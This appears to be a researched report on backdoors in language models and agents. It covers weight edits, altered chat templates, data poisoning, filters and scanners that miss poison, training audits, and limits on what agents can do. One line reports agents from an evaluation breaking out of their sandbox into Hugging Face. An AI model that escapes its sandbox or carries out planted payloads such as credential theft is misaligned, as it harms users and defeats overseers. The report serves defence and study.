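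A neuron is a small unit inside the network that responds to some inputs and not to others. Some neurons are dormant, so the model behaves almost the same without them. Zeng and colleagues changed the weights of seven of the more than 12,000 neurons, dormant and active, in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model with 8 billion weights. The edited model produced a fixed command when a trigger appeared in its task. They describe the method as needing no model training, although the version with the best overall results uses a few hundred training steps that adjust only the edited neurons.

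With 23 example transcripts, only seven of them containing the trigger, the edit made the payload appear on at least 98.8% of triggered test transcripts. Hu and colleagues put about 500,000 poisoned documents into pretraining to plant a command in a smaller agent, although the two teams measured success differently. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the Lazarus edit reached 51.0% with 23 transcripts and 83.7% with about 2,400. The payload never appeared without the trigger. For the Nemotron backdoor triggered through a tool's output, it appeared in none of 2,169 transcripts without the trigger, so the true rate is probably below about 0.14%.

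Ordinary tests would not have revealed the edit. The clean Qwen model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and the two edited versions completed 37 each. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the clean model solved 61.7% of problems per attempt, and the edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%. Editing may have made the model slightly worse, but the models attempted each command-line task only once, so the four-task difference could be chance. A buyer would also normally have no clean copy to compare with.

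Zeng and colleagues mostly measured these success rates on recorded transcripts, checking whether the model would predict each word of the payload given the words before it. That is a weaker test than letting the agent work freely. The attacker also has to know what format the victim's software requires for an agent's commands. When the team trained one edit to cover several formats, the Qwen model produced the complete payload 75% of the time in one format from the training data, 26% in another and 40% in a format absent from that data. So an attacker who sells a finished model still may not know enough about where it will run.

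Anyone who can write to the stored weights could make such an edit, including a stranger who republishes a public model under her own name or an employee of the original developer. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* adds compromised accounts, development pipelines and storage systems, and reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. Lack of skill may not be much of a barrier, since Zeng and colleagues credit the central idea to Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.5, which found it in February 2026.

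Strongly editing a few neurons leaves a pattern that a defender can look for. Zeng and colleagues gave AI agents one model at a time, with no clean copy and no hint about the attack. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified 73% of 114 edited models and wrongly flagged one of 103 clean ones, but it declined to give a verdict on nearly all the clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the clean models but also 47 of the edited ones. A simple statistical detector did best, flagging 32 of 35 edited models in its test set (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

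That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem for a platform that hosts many models. If 100 of 100,000 uploads contained such an edit, the detector would find about 91 of them but also flag about 9,700 clean models, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged models would be backdoored. The edited models in the test were also variants of three base models, all made by the same method. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam complains that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection or false-alarm rates, though the research paper does. His stronger objection is that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it.

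Comparing the model with the original weights is much more reliable, but the buyer must know which public model the seller started from. Honest fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while a Lazarus edit changes a few weight vectors by a lot. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires this comparison. A dishonest fine-tuning service could also plant its backdoor by ordinary training on poisoned samples, which would change the weights as broadly as honest fine-tuning does.

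### Files that come with the weights

An attacker can leave the weights alone and change the files that come with them. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single text a model takes as input, with markers showing who wrote each part. In GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, the template sits in the same file as the weights. A model's developers usually publish uncompressed weights, and volunteers make the compressed copies that many people run.

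Fogel and colleagues studied an attacker who republishes such a copy with an altered template, which passes hidden instructions to the model when the user's message contains a trigger. They tested this on eighteen models from seven families. With the trigger present, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average, and the attacker could make the models include the attacker's web address more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, performance did not measurably change. The altered files passed all the automated security scans on Hugging Face. Defences that look for malicious text in a user's message also missed the attack, because the instructions come from the template.

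In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) did something similar with the scripts and settings files that surround a model, in fifteen deployments. They split the condition between two files, so inspecting either one alone reveals little. They argue that developers routinely verify weights but protect these text files poorly.

Neither attack poisons training data or changes what the model has learned. Restoring the original file removes the behaviour. The template backdoor is therefore closer to a permanent prompt injection than to the backdoors in earlier sections, although it looks the same to a user. It should also be one of the easier attacks to stop. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for the platform to review each one.

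### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings a client can't catch a dishonest trainer, however careful the client is. Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on every test the bank runs, but the company can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the loan amount. It could sell that service to applicants.

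The trigger here is not a fixed pattern. It is a small change that someone with a secret key can calculate for any given input. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D behaves almost identically on an honestly trained classifier h and on the backdoored one h̃:

$$\Big|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\Big| \approx 0$$

An efficient test is one that a computer can finish in a reasonable time, so the definition doesn't rule out detection by somebody with unlimited computing power. The weaker version of the guarantee covers testers who can only send inputs and read the outputs, while the stronger version also covers testers who have the weights and the training data.

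For the weaker version, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to backdoor any classifier using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A tester without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. Seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones. The proof depends on the standard cryptographic assumption that nobody can forge the signatures. A company whose fine-tuning provider keeps the weights is in the tester's position, because it can only query its model.

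The stronger guarantee applies much more narrowly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for random Fourier features, a method that passes the data through a randomly chosen first layer and trains only what comes after, and for a similar network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer uses the client's data and follows the agreed algorithm, but cheats in choosing the random numbers it starts from. Telling her numbers from truly random ones would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable, one about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and one about finding a hidden group in a large random network.

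The stronger proofs show that no general-purpose detector can be guaranteed to work on every kind of model. But no language model in use today works like either of the two simple learners the proofs cover, so the proofs don't show that a hired trainer can hide a backdoor in a chatbot from someone who holds its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume it may contain a backdoor.

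Data poisoning seems unable to give an attacker this kind of protection. Goldwasser and colleagues already doubted that it could, since statistical tests on a model's internal signals can often pick out poisoned samples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives an argument that doesn't depend on any particular test. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule V, where V(x) is 1 if the input x contains a trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training samples. If ordinary training on those samples produces a working backdoor, then ordinary training can learn the rule. A defender who has equally many labelled examples can run the same training and use the resulting model, h, as a detector of triggers. Its error rate is no worse than the attacker's own:

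$$\Pr[h(x) \neq V(x)] \le \max(\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_0)$$

Here ε₁ is the share of triggers that fail to set off the backdoor, and ε₀ is the share of ordinary inputs that set it off by accident. An attacker can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn, because the model couldn't learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together with the number of samples when the secret was simple, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The argument does not apply to trainers who can write a secret directly into the weights or choose the random numbers.

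This result has limited practical value because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and a developer who doesn't know that its model has a backdoor has none. Kaneko treats finding them as a separate question and says that an attacker can make it difficult. The result is most useful after an attack is discovered, when the victim has logs of real triggers and wants to block new variations. It also assumes that the training samples resemble the inputs on which the backdoor will later operate, so it doesn't cover an attacker who designs special samples around her secret.

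### Checking a hired trainer

If inspecting the finished model can't rule out a backdoor, a client can try to check the training while it happens. Goldwasser and colleagues consider cryptographic methods by which a trainer proves that she ran the agreed algorithm correctly. Their strongest backdoors require only that the trainer choose her random numbers dishonestly, so the proof has to cover those as well. The client could supply the random numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. It also helps only a client who knows which algorithm it wants and is buying only computing power, since a company that hires a trainer for her expertise has no agreed algorithm to check against.

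A cheaper method is to repeat some of the work. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, describe a protocol called Proof-of-Training-Steps. After each training step, the trainer gives an auditor the new weights and a declaration of the recipe, including the batch of data and the random seed. The auditor starts from the previous weights, repeats the step for only the last layer or layers of the model, and measures the distance between the two results:

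$$\lVert W_{\text{auditor}} - W_{\text{trainer}} \rVert_2 < \epsilon$$

If the distance exceeds the threshold ε, the trainer did something other than what she declared. The auditor sets ε by repeating honest steps and seeing how much the results vary.

Seddik and colleagues tried this on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights during fine-tuning. The trainer claimed to have used a clean batch, but some of its samples were poisoned. Checking only the last layer revealed the false claim in most models when 10% of the batch was poisoned, but in one Llama model only when 50% was. Checking a few more layers improved detection. When the trainer instead hid one to three extra poisoned steps, these were even easier to detect. A check could be three times faster than the training step it verified.

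These tests are far from the conditions of a large pretraining run. One of Olmo 3's batches holds roughly 2,600 documents, so a trainer who swapped a single clean document for a poisoned one would change about 0.04% of a batch, some 250 times less than the smallest share Seddik and colleagues tested. Whether the check would notice is unknown. If it did, the auditor wouldn't have to repeat every step. With 250 poisoned documents in 250 different batches, an auditor who checked a random 1% of all steps would miss every one of them with probability

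$$(1 - 0.01)^{250} \approx 0.08$$

A sensitive enough check on one step in a hundred would catch the trainer about 92% of the time. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer, and the protocol works poorly with LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model, including the last layer, unchanged.

Even a perfect version of this check would only show that the trainer used the data she declared. If she truthfully declares a poisoned batch, the auditor repeats the step on the same samples, gets the same weights and approves. By Seddik and colleagues' definition, the check fails to detect an attack exactly when the trainer's declaration is true. An honest trainer who unknowingly used a contaminated community dataset would also pass.

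The check is still useful because it removes most of the extra influence that full control gives a trainer. A trainer who must use the declared data, loss, settings and random numbers can influence the model only through the samples. If the client also supplies the samples, the trainer has no influence left, as long as the client confirms that it received the weights from the last verified step and checks the files that come with them. A proof of training therefore leaves the client with the problem of dishonest data, which it has to solve by examining the data.

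### What a data poisoner has that a trainer lacks

Partial data poisoning gives the attacker less control, but it also has advantages that full control doesn't offer.

A data poisoner needs no access to the victim. She can post text on a public page and wait for a trainer to collect it, an attack Guo and colleagues describe. A dishonest trainer, by contrast, has to win a contract, and an insider has to hold a job or steal a password.

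She can also reach many victims at once. A hired trainer's backdoor affects her clients, and an altered copy of a model affects those who download it. A poisoned page in Common Crawl, or a poisoned dataset that others merge into larger ones, can affect several developers' models and everything that other companies build on them. She can still keep some precision. If the trigger is a company file path, like the one Hu and colleagues used, the backdoor would stay inactive in every copy of the model except those on that company's machines.

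Her third advantage is that the weights come from the honest developer. Most of the defences against Lazarus depend on finding a difference between the model in use and the original release. When the poison was in the developer's own training data, the original release already contains the backdoor, so a comparison won't reveal it. A company that fine-tunes the model and compares the result with the base will find only its own changes. Zeng and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures that record where a model came from and who altered it, but they note that a signature shows who signed a model and whether it has changed since, not whether it is safe. Someone who follows all their advice about provenance could still be running a poisoned model.

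Scanners that look for signs of a backdoor inside the model don't have this weakness, because they need no clean copy. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presented research towards such a scanner for models with public weights. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers identified three signals that can indicate a poisoned model. The Lazarus detector is more limited because it looks for a few neurons with unusually altered weights, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training on poisoned text to produce that pattern.

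Despite these advantages, the attacker doesn't know whether her samples will get past the filters or whether later training will remove what the model learned from them, and she can't try again if the attack fails. An attacker who wants to compromise one particular bank would do better to become its supplier. Poisoning public data makes more sense for someone who doesn't much mind whom she harms, or who can wait for a target to adopt a widely used model.

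The table compares the two threat models with the case of an attacker who changes a model after training.

| | Partial data poisoning | Full pipeline control | Changing a finished model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | None to the victim's systems. She publishes text or supplies data | Runs the training | Can replace weights or files before the victim loads them |
| Knowledge | Often nothing about the model, the settings or the other data | Everything about training, including test results before delivery | The finished model, but perhaps not the software it will run in |
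| Precision | Good for simple payloads, uncertain for commands. No chance to test the real model | High, because she chooses the loss and can retry | High in tests, lower when the command format is unfamiliar |
| Persistence | Has to survive the developer's later training | Has to survive only what the client does after delivery | The same for edited weights. An altered file works until someone replaces it |
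| Number of victims | Possibly several developers and all their users | The trainer's clients and their users | People who use the altered copy |
| Traceability | Poor. The source may be anonymous, and nobody can easily link a behaviour to a sample | Good. There is a named supplier, though she can blame the data | Fair. An upload account or an access log may identify her |
| Defender's best check | Examine the data before training | Supply the data and random numbers, and repeat a sample of the training steps | Compare the weights and every bundled file with the original release |

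## What a defender who holds the data can check

Under partial data poisoning, the developer can check the data, the training run and the finished model, and also decides what the model can do once it is in use. An attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned samples to plant a given behaviour, so a check can miss some and still succeed if fewer than that minimum remain. But the minimum depends on the payload and on how well the attacker chose the samples, and the developer knows neither.

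### Limits on each source

A record of where samples came from proves little by itself, because a dishonest supplier can write a convincing one, but it lets a developer limit how much any one source contributes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, suggest such quotas for data that many people supply. They reason that an attacker's effort grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data she has to compromise. Taking over one account is easy, but running hundreds takes work, and moderators may notice.

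The evidence on poison counts suggests limiting each source to a number of samples instead of a percentage of the data. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, a quota of 0.01% would let one source contribute 387,000 documents, about 1,500 times the 250 poisoned documents that planted a gibberish backdoor.

A low fixed limit on documents per source is hard to apply to web data. A limit of 50 documents per website would discard nearly all of Wikipedia, so the developer would have to exempt trusted sites. An attacker who posts comments on thousands of other people's sites would stay under the limit on each. Limits suit fine-tuning data better because dataset platforms record who uploaded what, although one person can open several accounts.

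### Filters and false alarms

Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches all 250 but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents. It then produces about 100,000 false alarms, and the share of flagged documents that are really poisoned is

$$\frac{250}{250 + 100{,}000} \approx 0.25\%$$

Only one flagged document in 400 is poisoned. Reading every flagged document at a minute each would take one person about ten months of full-time work. A filter with a tenth as many false alarms would still flag about 40 clean documents for every poisoned one.

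How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Finding out whether an attack took place means reading them, which is hardly practical. A developer who only wants to protect the model can delete them all unread and lose 0.1% of the clean data. That is a small loss in pretraining, where the Olmo team discarded more than 96% of its web documents anyway.

For a developer who deletes, the important number is the share of the poison that the filter catches. If 100 poisoned documents are too few to plant the behaviour and the attacker got n into the corpus, the filter has to catch at least

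$$1 - \frac{100}{n}$$

of them. That is 60% for 250 documents, 90% for 1,000 and 99% for 10,000. An attacker who can automate her work can therefore make up for a fairly good filter by publishing more.

Real filters raise more false alarms than the one in this example. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on a fine-tuning set without poison. One, which looks for words that are unusually frequent compared with a reference dataset, flagged 3.6% of the samples. The other, which asks a language model to judge each sample, flagged 7.8%. At that rate, it would flag 7.8 million of the 100 million documents.

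False alarms are easier to handle in fine-tuning, where the poison makes up a larger share of the data. If 100 of 10,000 samples are poisoned, a judge with the same error rate would flag about 770 clean ones. If it also caught all the poison, about one flagged sample in nine would be poisoned, and one person could read all the flagged samples in two days.

Filters do work on poisoned samples that look odd. Draganov and colleagues tested the same two filters on a conventional backdoor dataset whose trigger was a strange inserted word, and both caught every poisoned sample.

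### Poison that the filters missed

Draganov and colleagues then tested poison that doesn't look odd. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two open models on up to 52,000 short answers to ordinary requests. The answers were meant to make the model favour one of four targets, including Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom, but didn't mention the target. They asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourites. When the only defence was randomly deleting a tenth of the data, GPT-4.1 named Reagan 80% of the time. Models trained on a clean version of the data almost never named the targets.

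The two filters flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned samples, about the same share as in clean data, so their flags did not help identify the poison. This was the case even when the researchers told the judge which target the attack favoured and how the attack worked. Four statistical filters also failed. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped the attack for only one of the four targets.

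Having another model rewrite every answer helped somewhat, but not reliably. In GPT-4.1 mini, the rate fell from 78% to 24% for Reagan and from 59% to 22% for Stalin, but rose from 36% to 52% for the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates those for Reagan and Stalin. Still, a defence that is unreliable across targets is of little use to a developer who doesn't know the target.

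This result makes a clean filter report weak evidence that a dataset is safe, though it doesn't show that all poison gets through. The payload here is a preference, which is far simpler than a harmful command. In the main tests every sample was poisoned, which is possible only for an attacker who supplies the whole dataset. Success also depended on the share of poison. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Mixing a suspect dataset into a larger trusted one should therefore weaken this kind of poison, although Souly and colleagues found the opposite dependence for backdoors. The samples looked harmless to the researchers, but they did not formally test human reviewers.

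They also hid the preference behind a trigger, using a dataset that was half poisoned, and this version survived both the informed judge and the rewriting. The trigger was a topic, and related topics also partly activated the preference.

Questioning the finished model worked better than filtering the data, but mainly when there was no trigger. The researchers asked the models directly about their likes and had GPT-5 assess the replies. GPT-5 found something wrong in every evaluation of the models with an untriggered preference, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. This method did much worse on the backdoored models.

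A developer who learns of a trigger after release can search the training data for it to find the source, but this can fail too. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which about 0.003% were poisoned. The models learned to link a secret prompt to a secret response, although neither appeared in the data. The largest model, with 1.4 billion weights, ranked each correct token of the response among its 20 most likely. This is weaker than producing the response, but it would almost never happen by chance. Fine-tuning on a billion clean tokens did not change the result.

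However, an ordinary quality filter would have caught this poison. It reads as jumbled text, and a standard quality classifier run by Bouaziz and colleagues rated every poisoned sample as low quality. The experiment therefore casts doubt on searching for known strings but provides little evidence about filtering. Filters can miss readable poison, though, since Graf and colleagues' planted comments passed the Olmo team's filters at nearly the same rate as genuine ones.

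Bouaziz and colleagues planted a mark in training data so that the dataset's owner could prove that somebody had trained a model on it. Nobody can list the models trained on a withdrawn dataset, and such a mark could help identify them, but only if the publisher added it beforehand and it survived the developer's filters.

### Measuring how much poison a training recipe tolerates

A developer can also look for training settings that make backdoors harder to plant. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov start by measuring how vulnerable the current settings are. They add a test backdoor that is deliberately easy to learn, with a trigger that covers 5% to 10% of each input, and raise the poisoning rate until the backdoor's success climbs sharply, at what they call the resistance point. A realistic attacker would want a smaller trigger, which is harder to learn, so she should need a higher poisoning rate.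 The resistance point therefore gives a lower limit on the rate she would need, and the developer can measure it without knowing anything about the real attack.

They then search for settings, such as the learning rate, that raise the resistance point while keeping accuracy high. Most developers already run such searches for accuracy alone. The settings they found made the models three to five times as resistant to several kinds of backdoor. Accuracy fell only slightly, because it depends mostly on different settings than resistance does.

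These tests covered image and text classification, but Souly and colleagues' results from fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo support the same conclusion, because the attack needed more poisoned samples at lower learning rates.

Language model developers should record the resistance point as a number of samples. Suppose the test backdoor needs 50 poisoned samples in a set of 50,000, or 0.1%. If the set later grows to 500,000, a developer who relied on the percentage would expect the backdoor to need 500. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that it would still need close to 50.

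The lower limit is also less certain for language models. Muhamed and colleagues found that success depends heavily on which samples the attacker picks, so a careful attacker with a small trigger might need less poison than the test backdoor. A factor of three to five also helps little against an attacker who can post ten times as many samples for almost nothing. It helps more when combined with quotas, which make each extra sample expensive.

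The search compares settings over many training runs, which is practical when fine-tuning a small model but not when pretraining on a trillion tokens. A large developer would have to measure resistance on small models and hope that the settings rank the same way on large ones.

### Overwriting an unknown trigger

Zhao and colleagues propose a defence, P2P, for a developer who suspects poison but can't find it. The developer plants a harmless backdoor in the same data. In a set of reviews labelled positive or negative, for example, the developer adds a phrase to 20% to 30% of the samples and gives those samples new labels that mean the same as the old ones. After training, the developer adds the phrase to every input, so that the model answers with the new labels. The attacker's trigger then has little influence on the answer, because the model learned to link it to an old label.

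The team tested this on models with about 8 billion weights, poisoning 2% of the samples in most attacks and 5% in one. The defence cut attack success rates on text classification from above 90% to below 20% in every test, and to 2% or less when the task was sorting news stories by topic. On mathematical problems, it cut them from 85–94% to below 1%. Accuracy on clean inputs changed by about three percentage points at most, and often improved.

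An attack success rate just under 20% is still high if the attacker can try repeatedly. The defence also has to add the harmless phrase to every input. It suits tasks with a fixed set of answers, where the developer can replace the labels, but chat has no labels to replace. For generated text, Zhao and colleagues put a fixed prefix before the answer, but they did not test payloads such as harmful advice or hidden commands.

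In Huang and colleagues' agents, a second backdoor did not always erase the first, which is some reason for caution. In some agents the old trigger set off the new payload instead, which would be acceptable if that payload were harmless.

### Scanning the finished model

The scanner Microsoft announced in February 2026 searches a model's weights for a backdoor without being given the trigger or the payload. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes three signals the scanner is based on.

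Backdoored models tend to reproduce their poisoned training samples. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text, repeating this 510 times with different settings. In the test models with a fixed-sentence payload, between 54% and 95% of these outputs contained the trigger.

The second is that a trigger changes how the model processes its input. The trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. The model also becomes more certain of its next words, and its answer differs from the one it would normally give. The scanner collects strings that recur in the leaked text and scores each candidate x by

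$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x)$$

averaged over a few test prompts. L_attn measures how much attention the prompt pays to the candidate, L_ent how uncertain the model is about its output, and L_div how probable the model's normal answer remains. The Greek letters set the weight of each part. All three should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

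The third signal is that part of a trigger often works. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly. But in Souly and colleagues' Pythia tests, lookalike triggers soon stopped working during later training on clean data, so this signal is unreliable in a model that has been through a full training pipeline.

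Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed hostile sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In three of the five misses on the fixed sentence, it mistook a piece of the payload for the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. A rival scanner, BAIT, had a lower detection rate on each of the three model families where both finished, at 43% to 92% compared with 67% to 100% for theirs.

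None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm. With so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, so a platform that scanned thousands of uploads couldn't assume that most of the flagged models were backdoored.

The bigger problem for detecting partial data poisoning is that the test models were heavily poisoned. Bullwinkel and colleagues included the trigger in about half of the fine-tuning samples, roughly 1,300 in the fixed-sentence models, and trained until the models stopped improving. A model trained this way is likely to memorise its poison. Nobody has shown that a model would leak 250 documents that appeared once in a corpus of billions and were partly forgotten during clean training. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume throughout that the backdoor comes from supervised fine-tuning.

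The scanner is also designed mainly for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the first signal on a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used plain sampling rather than the scanner's full procedure, but it suggests that topic and tone triggers leak much less than string triggers.

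A defender who knows the payload may still be unable to find a trigger that depends on meaning, such as a particular year having arrived. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger of this kind. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Limiting what the model can do

All these checks are meant to find the poison or stop the model from learning it. Developers can also limit the damage from a backdoor they never find. They can give an agent only the access its task requires (least privilege), run its commands in an isolated environment that can't reach other systems (a sandbox), and require a person to approve risky actions. These measures work the same way whatever the trigger is, but each one stops only some payloads.

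| Payload planted in experiments | Limit that would stop it | What could still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Download and run a program (Hu and colleagues) | Network access only to approved servers | A malicious program on an approved server |
| Send the user's credentials to the attacker (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Keep credentials out of the agent's reach | Any credentials the task really needs |
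| Email the conversation to the attacker (Wen and colleagues) | Approval for every new recipient | Hurried approvals |
| Repeat the system prompt (Wen and colleagues) | Put no secrets in the system prompt | Nothing of value |
| Write insecure code (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Security scans and human review before use | Flaws that neither recognises |
| Slant opinions about a topic (Yan and colleagues) | None, because the harm is in the text itself | Everything |

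Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a busy engineer who had asked an agent to set up a machine could easily approve the command that Hu and colleagues planted. A list of permitted servers is a better barrier, because a command that contacts any other server fails, however plausible it looks. Approval also has to cover every command the agent runs, because an agent like the one in Pallakonda and colleagues' study runs the malicious command and still completes the user's task.

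Sandboxes can fail too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had started inside an OpenAI evaluation.

Zhao and colleagues tested Onion, an existing tool that cleans a model's inputs by removing words that don't fit the sentence. It cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 25.6% in one model when the trigger was made of odd characters, but only from 100% to 94.4% when the trigger was an ordinary sentence.

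A more promising idea is to monitor the model's internal signals for signs that a backdoor has activated. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which simple detectors distinguished activated from normal behaviour with a score above 99%, where guessing would give 50%. The builders of some of these detectors did not know the trigger. They didn't have to find it in advance, because the attacker supplies it when using the backdoor. But the tests used models that researchers had backdoored directly, and such a detector needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial chatbot don't have.

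### Checks for someone who only downloads a model

Someone who downloads a finished model cannot check its training data or how it was trained, and the remaining checks detect different attacks. An ordinary malware scan can find harmful programs in the model's files, and Microsoft treats this as the first line of defence against them, but it would not find a backdoor in the weights. Comparing the weights with the original release detects tampering after release, but not poison in the original developer's training data.

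For that last case, the scanner is the only check that looks for the backdoor itself, and its tests don't cover a small amount of poison in pretraining. It is still worth running because it needs no training and doesn't alter the model, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data may weaken a backdoor, so users who do this for other reasons may also get some protection.

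Someone choosing between models could prefer one whose developer publishes the training data. They can't read it all, but if anyone later discovers a trigger, outsiders can search the data for it and warn others, whereas only the developer can search a closed corpus.

Limiting what a model can do is the only check that works as well for someone who downloads the model as for its developer. A company that can't inspect a model should therefore decide what the model will be allowed to do before choosing which one to use.

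### What a small team can afford

If a team fine-tuned an open model on 10,000 samples from one community dataset, and an attacker had poisoned 1% of that dataset, the team would train on about 100 poisoned samples. That is more than the 50 or so that planted a one-word agreement to harmful requests. If the team instead took 1,000 samples from each of ten datasets, and only one was poisoned at the same rate, it would train on about ten poisoned samples.

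The attacker could respond by poisoning a larger share of her dataset, but that makes the poison easier to come across. If a share q of the samples is poisoned, the chance that a reader who looks at m random samples sees at least one is

$$1 - (1 - q)^m$$

To get 50 poisoned samples into the team's 1,000, the attacker would have to poison 5% of them. Someone who reads 60 samples would then have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one that is poisoned. Reading 60 from each of the ten datasets takes about ten hours at a minute per sample. The same effort is nearly useless in a pretraining corpus, where someone who reads 600 of 100 million documents has about a one in 700 chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

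Reading the data helps only if the reader can recognise a poisoned sample. A cheerful one-word reply to a harmful request is easy to spot, and so is a meaningless string in the middle of a question. Slanted answers are much harder to spot, and the samples in *Phantom Transfer* had no signs of poisoning that readers could notice. To detect mild bias, the defender could train one model with the suspect dataset and one without it, then compare their answers to questions on the topics the defender cares about.

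Fine-tuning a small model takes little enough compute that the team could repeat it at two or three learning rates, measure how many samples a harmless test backdoor needs at each, and then use the lowest rate that still gives good answers. The team also has the weights from before and after its own training, which would help if a trigger can be read from the weights of a fine-tuned model, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) argues. If the model only sorts messages into categories, the team could also use P2P.

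The team should first select and read the data carefully, because this costs little and covers the part of training that outsiders control. It should then give the model as few tools as possible. A chatbot that only answers customers' questions has no need to send email or run commands. Without those tools, a backdoor that every other check missed could still produce bad answers, but it couldn't send the customers' data anywhere.
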